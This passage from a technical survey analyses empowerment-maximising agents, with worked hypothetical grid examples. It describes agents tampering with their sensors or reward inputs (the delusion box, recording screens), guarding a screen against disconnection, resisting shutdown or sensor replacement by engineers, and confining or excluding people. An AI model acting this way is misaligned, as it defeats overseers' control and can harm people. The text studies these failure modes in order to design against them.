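Other agents can also be part of what an agent perceives and controls. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, studied empowerment as a drive for groups. In their first experiment, two agents shared a grid world, and their empowerment depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared. Capdepuy and colleagues then found that empowerment was highest at an intermediate point in the trade-off between the agents' freedom and the constraints they place on each other.

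A made-up case on the example grid shows how such a peak can arise. In it, the agent's sensor reports only how many of the four neighbouring cells are occupied, the other agents stand still, and the measuring horizon is one step.

| Other agents nearby | Readings the agent can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 bits |
| One, directly to the north | 0 or 1 | 1 bit |
| Two, one two cells north and one diagonally north-east | 0, 1 or 2 | 1.58 bits |
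| Four, one on each side | 4 | 0 bits |

When no other agents are nearby, the agent's moves don't affect its sensor. When it is surrounded on all sides, it can't move. Between these extremes, it can choose how many neighbours to have, so it would seek out other agents but avoid crowds. If its sensor measured position, as is usual, the same neighbours would only be obstacles.

Salge and colleagues note that empowerment led agents to form patterns in the 2007 group simulations. They also mention later work by Capdepuy and colleagues on how sharing a channel limits agents' empowerment and what this implies for coordination. An agent would approach any object that gave it more control over its sensor readings, so a tendency to gather doesn't show that the agents benefit one another.

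### POWER with a person and an AI in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) simulated a person and a more capable AI in a 31-cell maze. It measured POWER, so its results apply to empowerment only indirectly.

Harris and Suo first drew a reward function for the person and computed the person's best policy in a fixed environment, before the AI had learned to pursue anything. They then froze that policy and computed the AI's best response for its own reward function. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively constant while it learns. The two reward functions were statistically independent, so neither agent aimed to help or harm the other. Harris and Suo repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of their positions.

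They measured conflict by the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these combinations. A negative correlation means that positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. They ran the calculation with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), and with and without a rule that the two agents can't occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
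|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals were unrelated. When the agents could share cells, this was mainly because the person had less POWER when the AI was in a better position. In one comparison with short-sighted agents, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction lowered the person's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the person was, so the AI had little to gain by moving the person.

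Part of this effect comes from how the simulation assigns rewards. Each combination of the two agents' positions has its own random reward, so when the AI moves, the rewards available to the person change even if the AI is far away.

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents' interests less opposed, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way. It made far-sighted agents' interests more opposed. The AI had its highest POWER when the person was in a dead-end corridor, where the person's POWER was especially low, and the AI was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly when the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

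The AI gains from blocking because it has another way to influence the combination of positions. The gain can't come from removing noise, since the AI already knows the person's policy. An empowerment maximiser could value blocking for a similar reason if its sensor reported the person's position. Suppose the person will leave the corridor at the next step unless the agent closes a gate by remote control. The agent can then choose whether its sensor shows the person inside or outside, which adds 1 bit of empowerment if it can make this choice independently of its other actions. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, the agent gains nothing from the gate unless the person would get in its way.

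The person is worse off even if the agent never closes the gate, because their freedom to leave now depends on the agent.

Harris and Suo show that conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but their result comes from a single maze in which the human agent can't adapt to the AI. The agents pursued their sampled rewards rather than trying to maximise POWER or empowerment, and the POWER values describe how useful each position would be on average.

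### When a person is worth having around

A person's unpredictability lowers the agent's empowerment, but their help can raise it by more. Salge and Polani expect an empowerment-maximising robot to be drawn to someone who feeds or repairs it, if its forward model covers the time when the help arrives. A robot that considers only the next five steps has no reason to stay near someone who will repair it in twenty steps.

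Suppose the switch depends on a fuse. When the fuse is blown, the agent's setting has no effect and its sensor always reads "no power". A person who visits the room keeps the fuse working but reverses the switch 10% of the time, which leaves the agent with 0.53 bits of empowerment. Without the person, the agent has only 0.40 bits if the fuse is blown 60% of the time, so it prefers to have the person there. If the fuse is blown 30% of the time, the agent has 0.70 bits and prefers to keep the person out. Empowerment is the same with or without the person when the fuse would otherwise be blown about 47% of the time.

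The agent therefore prefers company only when it has no better source of the same help. With a fuse that never blew, it would have 1 bit of empowerment when alone, and would then have a reason to exclude the person. It would also prefer a helper who maintained the fuse and never touched the switch. Gallow's objection that disempowering people might close off options applies here, but only to people whose help the agent can't replace.

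Without such benefits, Salge and Polani expect a robot driven only by its own empowerment to drift away from people over time. Guckelsberger and colleagues similarly calculated that, in their dungeon, a companion maximising only its own empowerment would go to the middle of its room and avoid the narrow corridor, where it could make fewer moves. The companion followed the player through the corridor only when its objective also included its influence on the player's sensor, with a weight of at least 0.3.

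### From avoidance to removal

None of these simulations shows an agent that maximises only its own empowerment removing another agent for being unpredictable. The discs had no way to disable each other, so their main option was to keep away. Harris and Suo found that an AI could benefit from being able to confine a person, but they measured the benefit as POWER, not empowerment.

The companion shot and killed the enemy threatening the player, even when it was in no danger from that enemy, but only if the companion's objective gave some weight to the player's empowerment. Under this combined objective, it also killed the enemy threatening the companion. The enemies followed fixed rules that the companion could predict, so it killed them because they were deadly, not because they were unpredictable.

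Some pure empowerment maximisers shut out the lava in the block world, and the calculation is the same for a disruptive person. A direct test would put a pure empowerment maximiser in a room with an unpredictable but harmless agent and let the maximiser leave, shut the other agent out or disable it. If leaving meant moving to a smaller room, where the maximiser could reach 41 cells in five steps instead of 61, it would lose 0.57 bits of empowerment. The calculation predicts that it would accept a loss of up to that amount to disable the other agent, unless it would lose less by shutting the agent out.

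## Tampering with sensors and actuators

In the switch example, a sensor that recorded every reversal raised empowerment from 0.53 to 1 bit without giving the agent any more control over the switch. The formula reflects the world only through sensor readings, so an agent that can alter its sensors, or its own predictions of what they will read, can raise its measured empowerment without changing anything else.

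### Four changes that raise the value

An agent's measured empowerment can rise because it has upgraded or repaired its body, added a sensor that reports the agent's actions back to it, or come to rely on a false forward model. The table illustrates these four cases for an agent with a five-step horizon on the example grid.

| Change | Example | Measured empowerment | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
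| Upgrade | New legs that can also step diagonally | 5.93 → 6.92 bits | 61 → 121 |
| Repair | Mending a leg so that the agent can move west again | 5.17 → 5.93 bits | 36 → 61 |
| Reporting its own actions | A screen that shows the agent's last five actions | 5.93 → 11.61 bits | 61 → 61 |
| False forward model | Treating a random display as if the agent's actions controlled it | 5.93 → about 11.61 bits | 61 → 61 |

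The new legs and the mended leg let the agent reach more places. The screen and the false model nearly double the agent's measured empowerment without letting it reach any new places.

In the last example, a display shows a random number between one and a million at every step, and the agent's sensor reports this number and the agent's position. A correct forward model treats the number as noise, so the display adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. But suppose the agent has tried each action sequence once, and its forward model predicts that repeating a sequence will bring up the same number again. The model then predicts a different reading for almost every sequence.

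New sensors are harder to classify than new legs. Suppose the agent could always switch a lamp on or off as it walked, but couldn't see the lamp. A light sensor would add 1 bit to the agent's empowerment without giving it any more control over the lamp. Most people would still call this an upgrade, because the agent could now perceive an effect it really has on the outside world.

### A record of the agent's own actions

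On average, about 51 of the agent's 3,125 possible five-step action sequences end in the same cell and so produce the same position reading. With the screen, each sequence produces a different reading, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits. This is the maximum for five available actions over five steps, because a reading can't carry more information about the agent's choice of sequence than the choice contains.

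An agent using Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' path-based definition would gain nothing from the screen on this grid, because that definition already counts every route as a separate outcome.

If the screen records the agent's commands instead of the resulting movements, the agent's surroundings also stop affecting its empowerment. The gust of wind no longer matters, so one-step empowerment rises from 1.37 bits to 2.32. Five-step empowerment remains 11.61 bits even if the agent has no fuel or is walled into a single cell.

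An accurate logbook has the same effect. Suppose the agent writes down each action after taking it, and its sensor reads the page. There are 3,125 possible entries for five steps, so its empowerment is again 11.61 bits. But a logbook is an ordinary external object, and the agent really does control its contents. The agent might also need it to retrace a route or find a fault in its legs.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raises a similar case when it considers penalising empowerment to limit an agent's impact. If someone writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is maximal even if its impact is low. Conversely, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment.

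Tampering is therefore hard to distinguish from improvement. One possible test is whether the agent has gained control over anything besides the record. The screen and the logbook fail this test, and the new legs pass. But someone has to decide that control over cells counts and control over pages doesn't, which would be the wrong decision for an agent whose job was to write.

Tampering with actuators raises an agent's empowerment only if a sensor registers the result. A key connected to nothing gives the agent another action, but it adds no empowerment if the sensor reports only position. With a screen that shows every key press, a keypad with 1,000 such keys would raise five-step empowerment from 11.61 bits to 49.9. Each doubling of the number of actions would add another five bits. An agent with a recording screen could therefore have an incentive to keep acquiring hardware for keys and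 displays, even if that hardware had no other use.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) which kinds of agent would tamper with their own sensor readings if they could. Their agents are idealised planners based on AIXI. Every reading from the environment passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. As part of each action, the agent gives the box a program that determines what the box does to the reading. At first, the box passes readings on unchanged.

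Ring and Orseau considered four agents:

- A reward maximiser has the box show it the highest possible reward. If it would otherwise average half of that reward, it does this once it is at least two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- A goal seeker, whose goal is a particular pattern of observations, has the box produce that pattern.
- A prediction seeker scores by predicting its next reading correctly, so it has the box produce a simple sequence.
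- A knowledge seeker tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It doesn't keep using the box, because the output of its own program can't teach it anything about the world beyond.

Ring and Orseau support most of these conclusions with arguments, not full proofs, and they don't discuss empowerment.

An empowerment maximiser would use a delusion box differently from the first three agents. A reading fixed at its most pleasant value gives zero bits of empowerment, because every action leads to the same outcome. A random reading also gives zero bits, however surprising it is. The agent would most value an input that gives a different reading for each action.

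*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. By contrast, an empowerment maximiser would gain at most 1 bit of empowerment from a lever that switched the current on and off, and none from a current that was always on.

An agent gains much more empowerment from Ring and Orseau's box than from a lever, because it can make the box produce any of the sensor's *K* possible readings at the next step. Its empowerment therefore reaches the maximum of log₂ *K* bits.

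However, as with the unfenced cliff, the agent has this empowerment as soon as it can use the box, and using the box doesn't increase it. The agent therefore has a reason to stay where it can program the box, but not to replace its view of the world with false readings.

The result is different if tampering takes time. Suppose the agent can, in one step, irreversibly switch on a screen that replaces the position sensor and shows each later action. Before switching it on, the agent can bring about 842 different readings within five steps: 61 positions if it leaves the screen off, and 781 records if it switches it on at some point. Its empowerment is therefore 9.72 bits. Once the screen is on, its empowerment is 11.61 bits, so a greedy maximiser switches it on.

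### An absorbed agent or a guarded screen

An agent with a working screen has little reason to collect fuel or avoid people, except to keep the screen running. The screen needs electricity and someone could unplug it, so the agent may not be harmless.

Suppose there is a 2% chance at every step that someone disconnects the screen, which leaves the agent's sensor permanently blank. The agent's five-step empowerment then falls from 11.61 bits to 10.49. This loss of 1.12 bits is about twice the loss from the same risk of shutdown without a screen, because the agent has about twice as much empowerment to lose. If the sensor instead goes back to reporting position, the loss is about 0.6 bits. A designer could therefore weaken the agent's reason to defend the screen by ensuring that its ordinary sensors still work after a disconnection.

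Ring and Orseau reach a related conclusion about reward maximisers in the second part of their paper, where the environment can change the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, an optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The reward maximiser already receives the highest reward at every step, so it can lose only its ability to keep receiving it. The goal seeker might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

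The argument extends to an empowerment maximiser with the same box. Its empowerment is log₂ *K* bits wherever it can use the box, and zero once the agent is off. It would therefore care only about keeping the box and staying on. It would also be a more alert guard than the goal seeker or the prediction seeker, which cannot observe the outside world while they use the box. An empowerment maximiser can leave the box showing the real world, or have a screen show its actions alongside an ordinary camera picture.

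How much the agent does to protect its screen depends on how far ahead it plans. A greedy maximiser with a five-step horizon doesn't prepare for next week's power cut. For a long-range planner with γ = 0.99 and the same measuring horizon, the 2% risk reduces the discounted total from 1,161 bits to 352, so it would give up many bits to secure the cable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable tampering could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. This conjecture is about reward maximisers, and it extends to empowerment maximisers only if they plan ahead, predict distant threats and are capable enough to deal with them.

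### Present sensors or future sensors

Whether the agent wants the screen at all depends on how it values a future in which its sensors have changed. Let *σ* be the rule by which a sensor turns a state of the world into a reading. The agent could apply the rule it has now or the rule it will have then:

$$\max I\big(A;\ \sigma_{\text{now}}(R_n)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max I\big(A;\ \sigma_{\text{then}}(R_n)\big)$$

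Here *A* is the sequence of actions and *Rₙ* is the state of the world after *n* steps. Under the future rule, the agent's empowerment with the screen is 11.61 bits, so it fits the screen. Under the present rule, the agent calculates empowerment from what its position sensor would have read, which gives 5.93 bits with or without the screen. It therefore won't fit the screen if doing so would reduce the number of cells it can reach by even one.

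The usual definition implies the future rule, because sensors are part of the world and a correct forward model predicts what they will read. Researchers chose this feature deliberately. Salge and Polani want a measure that stays meaningful when a robot's body changes, so that it can identify desirable changes to the body as well as desirable places to be. But the same property also makes the measure rate a recording screen as a desirable change.

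Under the present rule, the agent can still value better actuators. If diagonal steps would let it reach 121 cells that its present position sensor can tell apart, the rule assigns 6.92 bits to having them. But the agent assigns no value to a new kind of sensor, because its present sensors don't register what the new one would report. It also has no reason to repair a broken sensor. If its only sensor always gives the same reading, the present rule assigns zero bits to every future, including one in which the sensor works again.

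### Deciding in advance what counts

The same choice arises for reward maximisers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) discusses agents that can change the program that calculates their reward. One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges imagined futures by its current reward function. By that measure, the agent gains nothing from rewriting the function.

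They illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds. By mistake, its reward function initially favours rocks. Visiting a user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also stand on special tiles to change the rewards itself. An optimal standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both.

In one version of the remedy, the agent takes into account that its future actions will follow whatever reward function it has then, so it protects the mistaken function by avoiding the user, and it collects rocks. In the other, the agent plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

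An empowerment-maximising agent could likewise judge futures by its present sensors, but the same difficulty would arise. Suppose engineers plan to replace a robot's position sensor with a thermometer. After the change, the robot would try to control temperature and might give up freedom of movement. If it plans far ahead and foresees this, it has a reason to stop the engineers. It would lack that reason if it ignored the effect on its later choices, but it would then sometimes begin projects that it later abandons.

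Freezing the formula doesn't stop the agent from changing what reaches an intact sensor. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call tampering with the inputs of the reward function. In their example, the agent sticks pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The present rule prevents this only if the agent can predict the outside world well enough to work out what an unobstructed camera would have shown.

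A designer could instead specify which variable counts, such as location. The agent would then gain nothing by adding a screen, but it could still tamper with the location reading. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. If an agent on the example grid could make its receiver report different coordinates for each action sequence, it would again have 11.61 bits of empowerment, all of which would appear to be control over its location.

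A designer could instead measure empowerment over the full state of the world, so that altering a sensor can't reveal anything that wasn't already counted. But then every trace of the agent's actions counts, including a logbook that the agent never reads. If the full state includes the agent's memory, a perfect memory of its last five actions gives the agent 11.61 bits of empowerment everywhere on the grid, so it would have no preference between open ground and a locked cupboard. To avoid this, the designer would have to exclude the memory, the logbook and similar traces, which again means choosing the variable over which to measure empowerment.

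In practice, the agent can't observe the full state and would have to infer it. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's objective should depend on its model of the world instead of directly on its observations. Such an empowerment maximiser would ignore false coordinates if it knew they were false. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the idea but acknowledges that it requires an accurate model. It argues that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways anyway, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. However, a bad model can itself give an empowerment maximiser high scores.

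### Exploiting errors in the estimate

A real agent has to estimate its empowerment, and if it chooses the state with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose empowerment it overestimates, even if it intends no deception. Suppose 100 cells all have a true empowerment of 5.93 bits, but the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The highest estimate will on average be about 0.75 bits too high.

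The errors also depend on the estimation method. Salge and colleagues could use sampling in the block world because that world was deterministic, so an agent that reached a reading once could reach it again. In front of the random display, the same method with 1,000 samples would count about 1,000 different readings and give an estimate of nearly 10 bits, although the agent's actions don't affect the number on the display. On open ground it could never count more than 61 different readings, so a greedy maximiser using this method would stay in front of the display.

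More data would correct this error, because repeating the same sequence would produce a different number. The error lasts longer if the forward model is fixed or if the agent controls what it learns from. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs may have a reason to preserve its current predictive model, since a different model could lead it to pursue something else. Preserving the model would also preserve any overestimate of the agent's control.

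One safeguard is to compare several plausible models and use the least favourable estimate. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes this approach for reward maximisers. For the display, this would give 5.93 bits if at least one model treated the numbers as noise. It wouldn't stop the agent from installing a recording screen, because the screen does respond to the agent's actions and every accurate model would give 11.61 bits.

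Klyubin and colleagues had to allow for unreliable estimates in an experiment with an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The robot tilted its head at random 1,000 times while a sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, which was a book for part of the time. An evolutionary search then looked for a two-state memory that would increase the robot's average empowerment. The calculation required the memory's state to be independent of the robot's actions. The samples were too small to guarantee this, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for any dependence.

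With this safeguard, the search tended to find a memory that did nearly as well as direct knowledge of the book whenever that knowledge made a significant difference to empowerment. Raising an estimate of empowerment can therefore also lead to a better internal picture of the world. But the search algorithm, not the robot, chose the memory, and it did so after the experiment.

### Sensors that evolved for empowerment

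No known experiment shows an empowerment maximiser altering its own sensors to raise its score. Even for reward maximisers, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes the empirical demonstrations as limited. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets a reward maximiser alter its sensors so that every later reading contains the largest reward the software can handle, about 10¹⁶. The tile would be useless to an empowerment maximiser because its actions would no longer affect the reward.

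In the closest experiments on empowerment, an outside search selects a sensor for an agent. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent with the same five actions as on the example grid near a source whose signal weakened with distance. Its sensor consisted of up to 20 detectors, placed anywhere in a 21-by-21-cell square around the agent, and reported which detector received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm varied the layout over 1,000 generations, in at least ten separate runs. It scored each layout by the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each detector.

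The best detector layouts, which nobody had specified, depended on how far from the source the agent started. When it started up to 11 cells away, the detectors formed a compact cluster that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. When it started 12 or more cells away, they formed an arc that showed only the direction of the source.

These sensors gave the agent real information about its surroundings, but the search could only choose sensors that did so, because all the detectors measured an external signal. A sensor with 20 detectors has at most 20 readings, so the agent's empowerment can't exceed 4.32 bits. A recorder that sorted the 625 possible four-action sequences into 20 groups would always reach that limit. If such a recorder had been available and had required the same resources, no arrangement of detectors could have given the agent higher empowerment.

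Klyubin and colleagues had also run the reverse experiment, evolving actuators for a fixed sensor, and found many different designs with equal empowerment. They attribute this to the agent's freedom to choose its actions, which can make up for differences in its actuators. They expect energy use and mechanical limits to narrow the range of good designs. Resource use would also matter for tampering, since a keypad with 1,000 useless keys is attractive only if the keys require few resources.

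### Skills that barely move

Better evidence that agents exploit this kind of measure comes from skill learning, in which a robot practises without a task. The learning system gives the robot a random label and rewards it if a second program can guess the label from what the robot does. This increases the mutual information between the labels, or skills, and the states that follow. The method is closely related to empowerment, but the agent maximises the information in the behaviour it learns, not the capacity of the states it moves to.

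With 16 equally likely skills, the mutual information can't exceed 4 bits. A robot can reach that maximum by walking in 16 directions or by standing still and holding its legs at 16 slightly different angles. Small movements are easier to learn, and their results are easier to predict.

In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found this behaviour in two established methods, DIAYN and DADS. Both trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, to strike poses instead of walking. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the trained robot's state changed less between the start and end of each run than that of a robot moving at random. In a hurdling task, the skills learned by both methods became less useful as training continued.

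The robots did not tamper with their sensors, which correctly reported their small movements. But they maximised the measure without gaining the kind of control the designers wanted. An empowerment maximiser would have less reason to stop at small movements, because its objective is not limited to 16 skills. An agent that can both pose and walk can reach more outcomes than one that can only pose. The maximiser might still stop at small movements if its empowerment estimate covered only a few action sequences.

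Earlier researchers had often dealt with the problem by counting only the robot's horizontal position, which is another case of a designer-fixed variable. This produced walking but neglected other skills. Park and colleagues made distance matter instead. Their method learns a map *φ* from states to points and rewards the robot for moving in the direction *z* that its current skill specifies:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^{\top} z\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\|x-y\|$$

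The constraint prevents the map from placing two points further apart than the states they represent. To earn a large reward, the robot therefore has to make a large change in its real state between the start *s₀* and the end *s_T*. The 16 skills that Ant learned with this method included walking, turning, flipping and three poses.

When a robot sees only camera images, a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room, so the difference between two images is not a very meaningful measure of the distance between states. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) therefore used temporal distance in *METRA*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. They report that METRA was the first unsupervised method to learn varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots from images alone.

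Even with these changes, agents with complicated bodies may need more guidance from designers. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) observes that such bodies can produce many distinguishable behaviours that aren't coherent or useful. It uses competitive games to determine which skills are worth learning, and mutual information only to organise them into a set that a person can control.

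Temporal distance would discourage some kinds of tampering but not others. A screen that shows the last five actions can change from any display to any other within five steps, while cells on opposite sides of the agent's range are ten steps apart. An agent that valued temporal distance would therefore prefer walking to watching the screen. But if it kept a logbook with permanent entries, no number of steps could turn one record into another that began differently, so the two would be further apart by this measure than any two places on the grid.

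## Whether a bounded horizon contains these behaviours

Designers of empowerment maximisers could try to prevent hoarding, resistance to shutdown and conflict with people by keeping the horizon short. An agent that counts only outcomes five steps away has no use for fuel it would burn later, or for protection against a switch that someone will press next week. For a greedy maximiser, this follows from the definition of empowerment, because the agent is indifferent between two next states if every sequence of *n* actions would produce the same sensor reading from either, whatever happens after those *n* actions.

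Simulations show the same effect. In *On Preferred States of Agents*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) studied an agent on a grid with a box it could push and a sensor that reported the positions of both. Empowerment was constant wherever the agent couldn't reach the box within *n* steps, and rose as the agent got closer than that. Anthony and colleagues call this the horizon effect.

Horizons have also stayed short because the computation required grows exponentially with *n*. The companion in the dungeon game looked two steps ahead, and the block-world agent could look 15 steps ahead only because it sampled action sequences instead of trying them all.

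### Measuring horizon and planning horizon

The argument that a bounded horizon contains these behaviours applies only to greedy maximisers. A long-range planner adds up the empowerment of states far beyond the horizon *n* over which empowerment is measured, so a small *n* doesn't limit how far ahead it plans.

Suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at every step if it stays where it is. It could instead take a detour that offers only 1 bit per step for ten steps and then 4 bits per step for ever. A greedy maximiser with a short measuring horizon compares 2 bits with 1 and stays. A long-range planner compares the discounted totals:

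$$\text{stay: } \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\qquad\qquad \text{detour: } \frac{1+3\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

The detour has the higher total when γ¹⁰ is more than 1/3, which requires a discount factor above about 0.90. With γ = 0.95, the totals are 55.9 bits for the detour and 40 bits for staying. With γ = 0.8, they are 6.6 and 10 bits. The longest detour the planner would accept for the same gain grows quickly as γ approaches 1.

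| Discount factor γ | Longest detour accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 0.95 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 109 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,098 steps |

These results hold even if the agent measures empowerment over a single step. They are calculated rather than simulated. The type of agent is still realistic, because a reinforcement learner that receives empowerment as its reward, such as Mohamed and Rezende's, learns to maximise a discounted sum of this kind.

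### Actions that take longer

The horizon for measuring empowerment is a number of actions, and an action can take any amount of time. In the two-disc simulation, each step lasted one second, so a four-step horizon covered four seconds. For an agent that places one order a day, the same horizon would cover four days.

Learning new skills can lengthen an agent's actions. Suppose the agent on the example grid learns to walk ten cells in any direction as a single action, and can still make single moves. With five actions, it can reach 681 cells instead of 61, so its empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to 9.41. The furthest cells are 50 moves away. If an operator will switch the agent off after 20 moves, the original agent has no reason to interfere at the start, but the agent with the new skill does, because the shutdown would cut short many of the action sequences it is counting.

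Delegation could extend the period much further. If an agent treats hiring a contractor and waiting for the result as one action, a horizon of five actions could cover years. This is a conjecture, since the simulations so far have used simple physical actions.

Researchers have a practical reason to build longer actions, since this reduces computation. Salge and colleagues describe a method called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and joins them into longer ones. On the open example grid, an agent could keep just one five-step sequence for each of the 61 cells it can reach in five steps. Joining these in pairs gives 3,721 ten-step sequences instead of about 9.8 million, and they still reach all 221 cells that lie within ten steps. Repeating the procedure gives 48,841 sequences of 20 steps instead of about 95 trillion.

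Salge and Polani discuss this method alongside several approximations that use neural networks, and expect researchers to find better ones. They regard the amount of computation required as an obstacle to building useful robots. If researchers overcome it, *n* will stay small only if the designer chooses to keep it small.

### Local gains and global structure

Even a greedy maximiser with a small *n* can end up in a position that is useful in the long run. Anthony and colleagues tested this by comparing empowerment with closeness centrality, which is high for states from which an agent can reach the other states in few steps on average. Calculating centrality requires a map of the whole world, whereas calculating *n*-step empowerment requires only a map of what lies within *n* steps.

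For the box world, they generated all 419,121 states that the agent could reach with 30 actions from its starting position. They then calculated empowerment over three, five and seven steps for different positions of the agent around the box. Wherever the agent could reach the box within the horizon, empowerment and centrality were strongly correlated.

They repeated the comparison in a network of 400,000 nodes, where a few nodes had very many links and most had few. Among the more central nodes, even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality. With more steps, the correlation weakened for these nodes because the agent could reach almost the whole network from any of them.

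Both worlds were static and contained no other agents, and Anthony and colleagues say it is still unclear what structure a world needs to produce this correlation. In some worlds, the two measures rank cells differently. Suppose a long corridor, one cell wide, joins two large rooms of equal size. The middle of the corridor has a shorter average distance to the other cells than any cell in the rooms, but it has only 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 2.32 in the open. A greedy maximiser starting in either room would avoid the corridor.

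A greedy maximiser can also travel a long way if every step increases its empowerment, as when the block-world agent picked up a block and built a bridge. For example, suppose the agent's sensor includes a fuel gauge, and cans of fuel lie in a row, one per cell. The agent picks up each can as it enters the cell. Each can holds two units and each move burns one, so the agent gains one unit per move. Because it can discard any amount of fuel in one step, each extra unit gives it more possible gauge readings. It therefore follows the row to the end, even though it never looks more than six steps ahead, and after 1,000 moves it has gained 1,000 units.

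### Slow dangers and distant benefits

A short horizon can also prevent an agent from avoiding danger in time. Suppose a greedy maximiser with a five-step horizon is in a valley, 30 steps from the only exit, and a flood will block the exit at step 40. The flood cannot affect the agent's choices before step 34, by which time it is too late to get out.

Salge and Polani call the time horizon a "critical limitation" for robots that maximise a person's empowerment. Such a robot might stop a bullet or prevent someone from falling into a pit. It would need a much longer horizon to accept a restriction now for a later benefit, as people do when they pass environmental laws. Salge and Polani therefore consider the method best suited to preventing obstruction and interference whose consequences are immediate. They say the formula doesn't rule out long-term effects, but accounting for them in practice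 would require methods that plan over longer time scales and at several levels.

A longer planning horizon can sometimes protect people. Suppose the person who reverses the agent's switch 10% of the time is also the only one who can repair it, and the switch will break after 20 steps. The agent has 0.53 bits of empowerment at every step if it lets the person stay, or 1 bit for 20 steps and then nothing if it locks them out permanently. A maximiser with a one-step horizon locks them out, but one that plans ahead with γ = 0.99 lets them stay, because the discounted totals are 53.1 bits with the person and 18.2 without.

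Christov-Moore and colleagues argue for long horizons on similar grounds. They expect agents that maximise empowerment over long periods to be careful about irreversible actions and to value other agents whose help they will need. They think restricting others for short-term gain is often a mistake in open-ended environments. They support this with theoretical arguments and other researchers' experiments on related objectives. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but suggest that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. Their proposal would remove the limit on the horizon that the case for containment depends on.

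### Options with no way back

Empowerment counts an outcome even if the agent could never recover from it. *Exploring empowerment as a basis for quantifying sustainability* (Kim and Polani, 2009) gives the example of a robot that can travel a distance *d* on one battery charge. If it goes further than *d*/2 from its charging station, it can't get back. But when it is fully charged at the station, its empowerment includes every position within a distance *d*.

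Their alternative, sustainable empowerment, leaves out such one-way trips. For a deterministic world in which the sensor shows everything,

$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{sust}}_n(s)=\log_2\big|\{s' : s' \text{ is within } n \text{ steps of } s \text{ and } s \text{ is within } n \text{ steps of } s'\}\big|.$$

Suppose the robot is on the example grid, can make ten moves on one charge and has a ten-step horizon. If only positions count, it can reach 221 cells from its charger, which gives 7.79 bits of empowerment. It can return to the charger from only 61 of those cells, so its sustainable empowerment is 5.93 bits.

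Kim and Polani calculated both measures over seven steps in a landscape with a ridge. The agent could always step down, but it could climb only small steps. Empowerment was highest on the low plain and on the ridge. It was high on the ridge because the agent could descend on either side. Sustainable empowerment on the ridge was more than 2 bits below its maximum, because the agent couldn't climb back up from most of the places it could reach.

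This correction changes which outcomes count but doesn't forbid irreversible moves. A planner that maximised sustainable empowerment would, if patient enough, leave the ridge for good, because the plain offers more places from which it could return. By the same reasoning, it might permanently remove a person if it would have more reversible options without them.

Sustainable empowerment also gives the agent no reason to accept shutdown. The agent can't return from being off, so an off switch that only it can press no longer adds an outcome. The correction does make some tampering unattractive. If an agent reads a logbook that permanently records each of its actions, it can never return to an earlier reading, so its sustainable empowerment is zero. But a screen that replaces the position sensor and shows the last five actions still gives the agent 11.61 bits over five steps, because it can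 change the display back.

Kim and Polani define the measure only for deterministic worlds. They suggest that a version for uncertain worlds could use the shortest expected time to return, but leave the details to later research. Their definition therefore doesn't specify how an agent should treat a 2% risk of shutdown.

### Limiting both horizons

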